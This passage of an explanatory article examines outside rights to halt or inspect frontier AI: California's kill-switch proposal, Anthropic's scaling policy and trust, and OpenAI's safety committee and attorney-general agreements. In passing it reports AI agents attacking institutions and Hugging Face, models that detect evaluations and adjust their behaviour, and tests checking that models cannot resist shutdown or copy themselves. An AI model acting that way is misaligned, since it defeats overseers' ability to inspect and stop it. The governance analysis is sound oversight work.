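# Standing outside rights to halt or inspect frontier AI, and whether they survive changes of leadership

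## What a standing right to halt or inspect is, and why it may not last

A standing right to halt or inspect frontier AI is a power held by someone outside an AI company, or outside the government that controls an AI system. The holder has this power before any emergency and can use it without asking for consent again. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A right to halt lets its holder make a developer slow or suspend work on a model, keep it from release, withdraw it or shut it down. A right to inspect gives its holder only access to models, records, staff or premises.

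Such rights became a practical question in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on computer networks with little supervision) attacked governments, banks and companies. That November, California governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's advice. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the panel wants state officials to be able to order an immediate shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares this power, popularly called a kill switch, with the safety systems that halt a refinery or a chemical plant in hazardous conditions. Unlike those systems, which need nobody's permission, a legal kill switch depends on an official who still has the job, is willing to give the order, and can get a company to obey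 it.

### The parts of the right

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches while leaving unclear who activates them (the holder), what they shut off (the power) and when their use is justified (the trigger). Whether the right has any force depends on two further parts: the instrument that makes it binding (a pledge, contract, company charter, court or agency order, statute, treaty or hardware lock) and the remedy if the developer refuses.

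The California proposal covers all five. State officials would hold the right. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes shutdown procedures that include stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. The trigger would be a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, that the developer cannot or will not act on. The instrument would be a statute, which the legislature has yet to write. If the developer refused to comply and appealed, the order would stay in force while the courts heard the case. This matters because an appeal that suspended the order could let the developer carry on for months.

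Vagueness about a right's holder or trigger can hurt developers as well as the public, because a precise right also limits its holder. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that recent federal commitments on AI name no agency to judge whether companies comply and no threshold for a breach, so they lack both a holder and a trigger. Cato concludes that the executive can punish a company without much justification, and that a future administration might do so because it found a model "too woke".

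A right to inspect does not by itself include the power to halt. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows an account of accountability in which an overseer can observe conduct, demand a justification for it, and impose consequences. A right to inspect lets the overseer observe and perhaps gives it an opportunity to demand a justification. Imposing consequences takes a further power, and an inspector without it can only try to persuade somebody who has it. Rost asks separately whether outside mechanisms have the authority to "correct, constrain, or halt" a system. The US Food and Drug Administration can both inspect medical devices that use AI and impose consequences. It reviews them before sale and collects reports of harm afterwards, and it can also order changes to labels, issue recalls and withdraw its authorisation.

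A company's own promise to stop is weaker than either. Even if the promise is sincere and describes its trigger in detail, the company decides whether the trigger has occurred. No outsider has a right to enforce the promise, and a company that breaks it usually faces only embarrassment.

### Promises that are cheap to make

Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model ever shows some dangerous ability. No such model exists yet, so keeping the promise requires no sacrifice, and regulators, customers and staff immediately trust the developer somewhat more. Years later, the developer builds such a model. It is probably the most valuable thing the company has ever made, and a rival may be close to having one like it. The company has already benefited from the trust, so a purely self-interested management considers only how breaking the promise would hurt the company from then on. Outsiders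 can foresee this when the promise is made, so they trust it less.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It calls a commitment credible when the other side believes that its maker will keep it. Game theory has a stricter test, which is that keeping the promise must be the rational choice when the time comes to keep or break it. The problem has the same structure for companies, although their promises ought to be easier to enforce because companies are subject to courts. A self-interested party keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain.

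The gain from breaking an agreement (G) may grow after the parties have settled the penalty (P), which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. To use invented figures, a $1 billion penalty would deter a company from releasing a forbidden model worth $500 million to it, but not if the model turned out to be worth $20 billion. The problem is worse than usual with AI because the restricted technology is itself a source of wealth and power. Sums that look enormous now may look trivial to whoever has the system, and a state that has outgrown its rivals may stop caring what they think of it.

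The type shift problem is that the people in charge, or what they want, can change. In game theory, a party's "type" is the set of characteristics that others cannot observe, in this case how much it would want to exploit its advantage. Standard models treat the type as fixed. But governments and companies replace their decision-makers, and those who stay can change their minds, perhaps because power has come within reach. Patell and Guest show formally that a signal that would be credible from a party whose type is fixed can fail if its type can change. For example, outsiders may be able to trust a chief executive's word and still learn little from it about how the next one will act.

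Spending money at the start to prove good faith doesn't help much either. An aggressive actor gains at least as much as a restrained one from being trusted, so it will spend the same amount, feign restraint and wait. Money already spent doesn't affect the later choice to keep or break the promise. Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that apply only on a breach, such as a deposit that the promiser forfeits (they suggest AI chips housed abroad), and in "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the forbidden option altogether. They acknowledge that the stronger versions are speculative. They also argue that reassurance may need to last only until the strategic situation changes, so a commitment that would eventually fail can still be worth having.

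An outside right to halt takes the decision away from the party tempted to continue. But the holder of that right has its own priorities too, and these can change at the next election.

### Binding a successor

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs 2015) defines entrenchment, in its most general sense, as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. Standing rights are better suited to a narrower definition, under which a rule is entrenched if it is harder to repeal than it was to adopt. An ordinary statute has no such protection on its face, and lawyers have long held that a legislature cannot add it. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, stated this rule for Parliament. He took from Cicero the point that repealing a law also repeals any clause in it that forbids repeal (Sanders 2021, *State Con Law Case of the Week*).

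American courts adopted the principle that one legislature cannot bind the next. Ohio had once "permanently established" a county seat by statute, and in 1879 the Supreme Court let a later legislature move it, because each legislature has to be free to deal with the circumstances of its own day. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) makes the leading case against the rule, but it accepts that the Court treats the rule as a constitutional axiom, and nobody drafting an AI statute could safely assume that the case against it will prevail. There is also a respectable argument for the rule, which applies to AI with some force. Later legislators know more than earlier ones, and a shutdown power that suits the models of 2026 may be badly wrong for those of 2031.

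One way around this rule is to require a supermajority for repeal, but the requirement has to be in a constitution, which is far harder to amend than a statute is to pass. A statute that required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal would be subject to the same rule.

Another is to give the power to a body that politicians do not control, as many countries have done with central banks. Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians must then find it difficult to take the power back, a condition people often overlook. In the United States that became much less likely on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Trump could fire two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Congress had allowed presidents to remove the commission's five members during their seven-year terms only for inefficiency, neglect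 of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired the two Democratic members in 2025 without alleging any of these. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that all that survives of the 1935 precedent for independent agencies is an exception for a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. An agency that could order a developer to shut down a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power. Congress could still create one, but it could no longer stop a president from dismissing the officials who gave the order.

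Treaties move the decision to international bodies that domestic politics can't easily influence. Levinson and Sachs cite research finding that new and shaky democracies tended to favour binding obligations in the human-rights agreements of the late 1940s, to constrain undemocratic successors. Established democracies and dictatorships tended to reject them. If that pattern holds for AI, it is discouraging, because the two leading AI powers are an established democracy and a one-party state.

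The remaining method leaves repeal legal but discourages it. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security, the American public pension system, so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it, and it has relied on the people who receive or expect its payments to defend it. Contracts can also discourage repeal, because a government that changes its mind may owe damages, although the Supreme Court has wavered between enforcing such contracts and holding that a state cannot bargain away its sovereign powers. California's panel may have proposed a version of this method, intentionally or not. It recommends that the state license AI auditors and put a surcharge on their fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Licensed auditors and researchers with cheap computing would both have reason to fight repeal.

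### Four ways to fail

All these devices guard against repeal. Repeal is the most visible way for a right to end, because somebody has to hold a vote or sign an order, and opponents can object.

Non-enforcement is less visible than repeal. The legal power stays in place, but its holder declines to use it, as happened with the American law against TikTok. Entrenchment does little to prevent this, because it only makes a law harder to repeal.

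Capture means that the holder of the right comes to serve the party it is supposed to check, or political leaders with other aims. It need not involve corruption. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they keep getting work, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The panel suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies. That would remove the pressure, but it would give companies a reason to try to capture the state officials instead. Federal testing shows that political capture can happen without a change in statute. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, a White House office now receives informal reports from staff at the government's AI testing centre, which is nominally an independent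 division of the Commerce Department.

A right can also fail because using it no longer achieves anything. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an off-switch takes "technical, institutional and legal capability". A legal right provides only the last of these. Al Bayan notes that the California report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. The report recommends that technical bodies regularly test shutdown procedures, partly to make sure that a model cannot resist them or copy itself elsewhere. Inspection can also become ineffective. Rost points to recent models that detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so an inspector with full access may still reach the wrong conclusion.

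### How quickly the odds run down

Small yearly risks add up faster than one might guess. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a right has a 15% chance of lapsing each year from any of these causes, and that a lapsed right never comes back. Its chance of surviving ten years is

0.85^10 ≈ 0.197,

or about 20%. Nobody has measured the 15%. It works out at a 48% chance of lapsing in any four-year presidential term, so one can think of it as roughly a coin toss per term. In reality the risk would bunch around changes of leadership, where the formula spreads it evenly.

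Now give the same right to two holders, either of whom can use it alone, and let each face the 15% risk independently of the other. Protection fails only if both rights have lapsed, so the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − 0.197)^2 ≈ 0.355,

just over 35%. That is a real improvement, though a smaller one than halving the yearly risk for a single holder, which would bring the figure to about 46%. The words "either of whom" carry a lot of weight too. If the two holders had to act together, the chance that both rights last the decade would be about 4%.

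Independence is a strong assumption, and most of the gain can disappear without it. Suppose each holder's yearly risk is still 15%, but most of it comes from a 10% chance each year of an event that ends both rights at once. The chance that at least one right survives then falls to about 28%. If every lapse has a shared cause, the second holder adds nothing and the chance returns to 20%.

Two bodies that hold a right to halt or inspect can easily fail for the same reason. After *Slaughter*, a president could dismiss at will the members of two federal commissions with executive powers over AI, so one election could disable both. A state agency and a federal agency make a better pair, but Congress can preempt state law (displace it with federal law) and then leave the federal power unused. Holders in two different countries would be safer from any single election, but no safer from a developer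 that had lost control of copies of its own model.

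## Anthropic's pledge to pause and the trust that elects its directors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted two of the weaker mechanisms for halting frontier AI. It publicly promised to stop work if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it created a trust that elects most of its directors. The promise lasted less than two and a half years. The trust still exists, but since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 it has shared power with the founders, who hold a special voting share.

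### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, once a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place or stop work. If X is helping a novice make a biological weapon, Y might be a filter that blocks such requests, together with security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model. Until a model can do X, the developer can continue without putting Y in place. Much of the appeal is that people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can therefore still agree on the rule.

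Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy on such commitments, as it recalls in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, for each. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

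Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the pledge, describing a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The word "train" matters because a company that promises only not to deploy a dangerous model can still build it and use it internally, and somebody can still steal it.

As a right to halt, though, the pledge had no outside holder. Anthropic judged its own compliance, and it could also rewrite the policy.

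### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, a short unsigned summary, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do together. The policy also commits Anthropic to a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for outside review.

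For at least one threshold, the required response is now much milder than a pause. If a model crosses AI R&D-4, which concerns the ability to do AI research, Anthropic must publish a case that identifies the risks of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and the company's measures against them. According to the same summary, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling this out is becoming difficult". An if-then commitment works best when everyone can tell whether its condition has been met, and in this case Anthropic itself was no longer sure.

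Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The condition about competitors has a weightier argument behind it, which is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies will build the dangerous models anyway and the careful one will lose its influence over how the industry behaves.

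The obvious reply is that such a condition releases Anthropic from its promise in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety policies, reportedly lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 for the 2023 policy to 1.9 for version 3.0, which it classes as "weak". Anthropic's argument, even if sound, also applies to other pledges, because nearly every frontier developer has a close competitor and so could give the same reason for dropping a promise to pause.

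All of this happened without a change of leadership. Anthropic's seven founders were still together five years later, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* points out, and Dario Amodei was chief executive throughout. Patell and Guest's power shift problem fits the case better than their type shift problem, because the people stayed the same but had more to lose by stopping. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions after the rewrite, between April and July 2026.

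On the day of the listing, Amodei made a new promise: "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. He also wrote that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds firmer than the 2023 pledge, but it specifies no capability or safeguard, so an outsider would struggle to show that he had broken it. It also fits poorly with the prospectus Anthropic had filed weeks earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads that document as saying that Anthropic will unilaterally admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

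### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust gives people outside the company some real power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Delaware law therefore lets them put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so, because in an ordinary company only shareholders elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the arrangement in 2023, presents the trust as a remedy because its five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, choose a growing share of the board.

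The trust elects directors through a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits. Under the original plan, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board later grew to seven seats, four of which the trust fills. Anthropic had promised the trust a majority within four years, and announced in April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given it one. The trust's directors were therefore not yet a majority when Anthropic dropped the pause pledge that February.

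Their majority was also short-lived. Jay Kreps, another director elected by the trust, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

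The trustees have changed more than the founders. The first five included two people known for work on AI risk, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Both had left by the time *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, raised concerns about who would replace them. Later appointments include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, remains the chair. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. To thezvi, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which matters if trustees have to judge whether a model is dangerous.

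### Whether electing directors is a right to halt

The trustees can elect and remove Anthropic's directors, but they cannot themselves order the company to stop training a model or withhold it from customers. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The directors can do all of these things if they choose.

Anthropic expected the board to make the consequential decisions and never presented the trust as a way to halt work in an emergency. The trustees were to concentrate on long-range questions, such as whether executives had good reason to check new models for catastrophic risks. The board's own role in a release is also uncertain. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studied the prospectus, said he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful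 but potentially dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee. Its two members at the time of the filing, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills.

The trustees' right to information is narrow too. Anthropic must give them notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. The examples given are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Neither example covers releasing a new model to customers, so the trustees may depend on directors or staff to tell them about a release in time.

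Still, the trust is much stronger than the pledge. The trustees can replace a director without proving that anyone has crossed a threshold, and management cannot abolish the trust by publishing a new version of a policy. However, Anthropic's 2023 description includes "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities rise as the trust gains seats, so the trust becomes harder to change as its power grows.

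Anthropic gave no percentages in that description. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, based on charters obtained from the State of Delaware, found the vote under the name "Transfer Approval Threshold" and still considered earlier worries about the trust justified. By October 2026 the charter had changed so that nobody could convert the Class T stock into ordinary stock unless the trust agreed. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not then public. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) in June judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate it.

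### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, the trust still elects and removes most of the board through its Class T stock. But the founders gained 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, through a single Class F share held by a company they own together.

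The founders' share was added late. Anthropic's first draft of the prospectus gave control to the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compared seven drafts. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in proportion to everyone else's shares, so the other stockholders decide.

This arrangement protects the trust from outside investors. The public's Class A shares together carry at most 49.9% of the general vote, however much their owners invest. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, but thezvi lists both among the holders of Class N shares, which have no general vote. These shares usually become voting shares when an unrelated buyer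 acquires them. A new investor could therefore gain votes by buying Amazon's shares, though not enough to outvote the founders.

On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trustees if the employees side with them, so the listing does not protect the trust from insiders. Non-founder employees vote on a few special matters through their own class of stock, Class E, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. That may make them less eager for profit than ordinary shareholders, though they could still be loyal to the managers they work for.

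Anthropic also planned for the founders' departure. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days. The Class F and Class E shares disappear when the transition ends, 540 days after the number of founders first falls below three. thezvi concludes that the trust will then run the company. This is unusual among devices for binding a successor, because a change of leadership would strengthen the outside holder.

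### A disputed release

Suppose Amodei has left, a new chief executive wants to release a model quickly, and several large new investors agree, but the trustees think the model is unsafe. They could take roughly five steps. No published timetable covers the whole sequence, so most of the times below are estimates.

1. They find out. If the release involves none of the actions that require notice, this depends on someone telling them. It could take a day, or they could read about the release in the news.
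2. They advise the board and the chief executive to wait. They can do this within hours, and the chief executive can ignore them.
3. They ask the directors they elected to call a board meeting and vote to hold the model back. This might take a few days. If all seven seats are full and the trust's four directors agree, they win by four votes to three.
4. They replace any of those directors who refuse. Removal could be quick, since nobody else holds Class T stock, but finding a successor may take months. Kreps's seat stood empty for more than four.
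5. The new majority dismisses the chief executive. The vote itself could take a day, but it might not hold. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and after a revolt by staff and pressure from investors he was back four days later.

The fourth step can fail if the trustees have no replacement director ready. Suppose one of the trust's four directors sides with the chief executive, so that the board favours release by four to three. If the trustees remove that director and leave the seat empty, the vote is tied at three all. Under the charter that loops described before the listing, the chief executive would break the tie, and the release would go ahead. To win, the trustees need a replacement who is willing to start at once, and they would be wise to choose one before any dispute begins.

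The new investors could do little by themselves while the founders' share exists. Their best chance would be a split among the founders. If Amodei had also given up his place in the founders' company, six members would remain, and if they tied three to three, the Class F share would follow the other stockholders' vote. The investors could still win only the three seats that the trust does not fill. According to thezvi, the chief executive would have to win over the founders and the employees to remove the trust.

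Once the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once favoured staggered terms as a defence against hostile takeovers. Here, staggered terms would slow new investors, who could not replace all three of the other directors in one election. They could also slow the trustees, if the trustees had to wait for a term to end before replacing a director who had turned against them.

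A patient chief executive might wait for the trustees to be replaced rather than fight them. Every trustee's term ends within a year, and Anthropic has a say, though not a vote, in who comes next. After a few agreeable appointments, the trust would still have all its legal powers, but its trustees would not want to use them.

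## OpenAI's safety committee and the two state attorneys general

OpenAI has already been through the kind of dispute with a chief executive that Anthropic's trustees might one day face. Since 2025 it has also had obligations to two outside officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and the nonprofit's board kept formal control of both. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake, according to an open letter by Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, former OpenAI employees and others.

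On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to remove him, and no court overturned the decision. But more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them along with Altman. The offer made the threat believable, because the staff could continue their work at the company that already supplied OpenAI's computing. Some investors considered suing. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

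The agreements could make investors and employees accept losses, but they couldn't make anyone keep working at OpenAI. So the board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the people who supported him. Stopping a single release would require less of the staff, who would only have to hold back one model. But a long halt would threaten the value of their shares, much as the dismissal did, and any director considering one knows that most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats.

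*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023. OpenAI's *Our structure* maintains that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the business. OpenAI is right about formal authority, but that authority did not prevail in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman as CEO and he was reinstated within days.

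### What the 2025 agreements require

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware had a say in the plan because the parent was a charity. California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". They let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025 in return for about 20 commitments.

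The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. It alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of stock called Class N, however few ordinary shares it owns. Fortune (2026) therefore confuses ownership with control when it describes the Foundation as having ceded 74% control.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, holds the right to halt. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement between Bonta's office and OpenAI, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". Unlike Anthropic's old pledge to pause, this power can be used without a specified trigger, so the committee can stop a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. But no finding obliges the committee to act, so an outsider would struggle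 to prove that it should have.

The agreement also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right might cover training and testing as well as releases, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Its scope is hard to tell because it follows the committee's practice before the restructuring and a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI also has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions, according to a second report from the campaign, Not For Private Gain (2026).

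On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests on these issues, a stricter rule than the one for Anthropic's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) confirms that OpenAI wrote this duty into the company's certificate of incorporation. A director who wanted to delay a profitable model could cite the certificate if investors complained.

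But loyalty to the mission does not always favour delay. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing that a future with broadly distributed power is safer. A director who agreed with them could approve a risky release without considering shareholders' interests. Fortune also found that OpenAI had removed every reference to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax filing. The removal is concerning, but it probably leaves the legal duty unchanged, because the agreement takes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

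The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which contains another promise to halt. The Charter says that if a careful, "value-aligned" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

### What the attorneys general can see, and whom they can sue

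California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. He can hire experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI must also tell him in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't specify how far in advance. Members of one Foundation committee must be available to meet his staff twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter.

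These terms would alert him to an attempt to dismantle the structure, but not necessarily to a dangerous model. The agreement includes a general promise of timely information about OpenAI's operations, but it does not specifically require notice of a release, a safety incident or a committee decision. It also gives his office no right to examine a model.

If OpenAI breaks a term of the agreement, the attorney general or OpenAI's nonprofit can take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. They are the only parties to the agreement, so it gives the public no right to sue. It also sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would decide the remedy. Still, it gives an outsider, the attorney general, a way into court that an ordinary public benefit corporation does not.

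Both attorneys general can also sue under charity law if the Foundation's directors breach their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that this would include the committee releasing a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Suing is the closest either official comes to having a right to halt, but it is slow. They would have to find out about the release, then persuade a judge that the directors had acted from the wrong motives, while the directors insisted that they had weighed the risk honestly. Unless the judge issued an emergency order, customers might be using the model long before a ruling. The attorneys general can also enforce only the powers that the nonprofit's board actually has, a limit that Not For Private Gain raised while the plan was still under negotiation.

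OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but it is part of the company's structure. The two state attorneys general are outside the company and have to go to court to intervene. The arrangement depends heavily on whether the committee would oppose the company.

### How independent the committee is

The Foundation's board, which no shareholders elect, appoints the committee. In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The tenth, Zico Kolter, chairs the committee, and the agreements bar the chair from the company's board. Every other committee member must therefore also be a director of the company the committee reviews.

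Six of the ten directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a firm that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The Foundation owns a stake worth close to $200 billion and will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaign warned in 2025 that these extra shares might bias the committee towards speed. Anthropic's trustees don't face this financial conflict.

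At least one more director was supposed to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. By early September, OpenAI had not named one. In July it had added two directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but it put them on both boards. Each runs a company that buys OpenAI's products. Their appointments raised the number of directors serving on both boards from seven of eight to nine of ten. If one of those nine gave up a company seat to meet the requirement, eight would still serve on both.

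The committee's members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. In May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit, Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although it can veto the company's releases.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested the delay of a model twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony weakens a claim by Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted when the restructuring went through. Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The committee therefore does more than approve whatever the company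 proposes, but the public does not know when or why it asked for the delays. OpenAI might still resist a long delay even if it readily accepts short ones.

### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back its own work more than once in 2026. In August, it paused some training and testing of its Astra models until it could improve security, because it had concluded that they might have critical cyber capabilities. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. A month later, it decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

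No public evidence shows that the committee ordered any of these pauses. The CBS News report presents the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's and does not mention the committee. That omission is only weak evidence that the committee was not involved, because its two formal delays became public only when Kolter testified about them. Still, the available evidence suggests that executives made the decisions. The pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes stop when its management wants to, but not that an outsider could make it stop.

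After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier security failures. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever safety information its directors receive, so he would know about the failures only if the executives had told the board, and the committee cannot veto a test it doesn't know about.

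OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, gives little guidance on who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, so it does not mention the committee's power under the agreements to stop a release. The framework anticipated another update, before any model reached the critical level, to set out the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI classed Astra as critical before making that update. It had announced in August that it would revise the framework, and Not For Private Gain credits it for this but objects that the safeguards should have come before the model.

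The campaign also criticises a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. It omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches the critical level. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer policy, so the commitment to stop is in the document that is harder to enforce.

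### California goes to court

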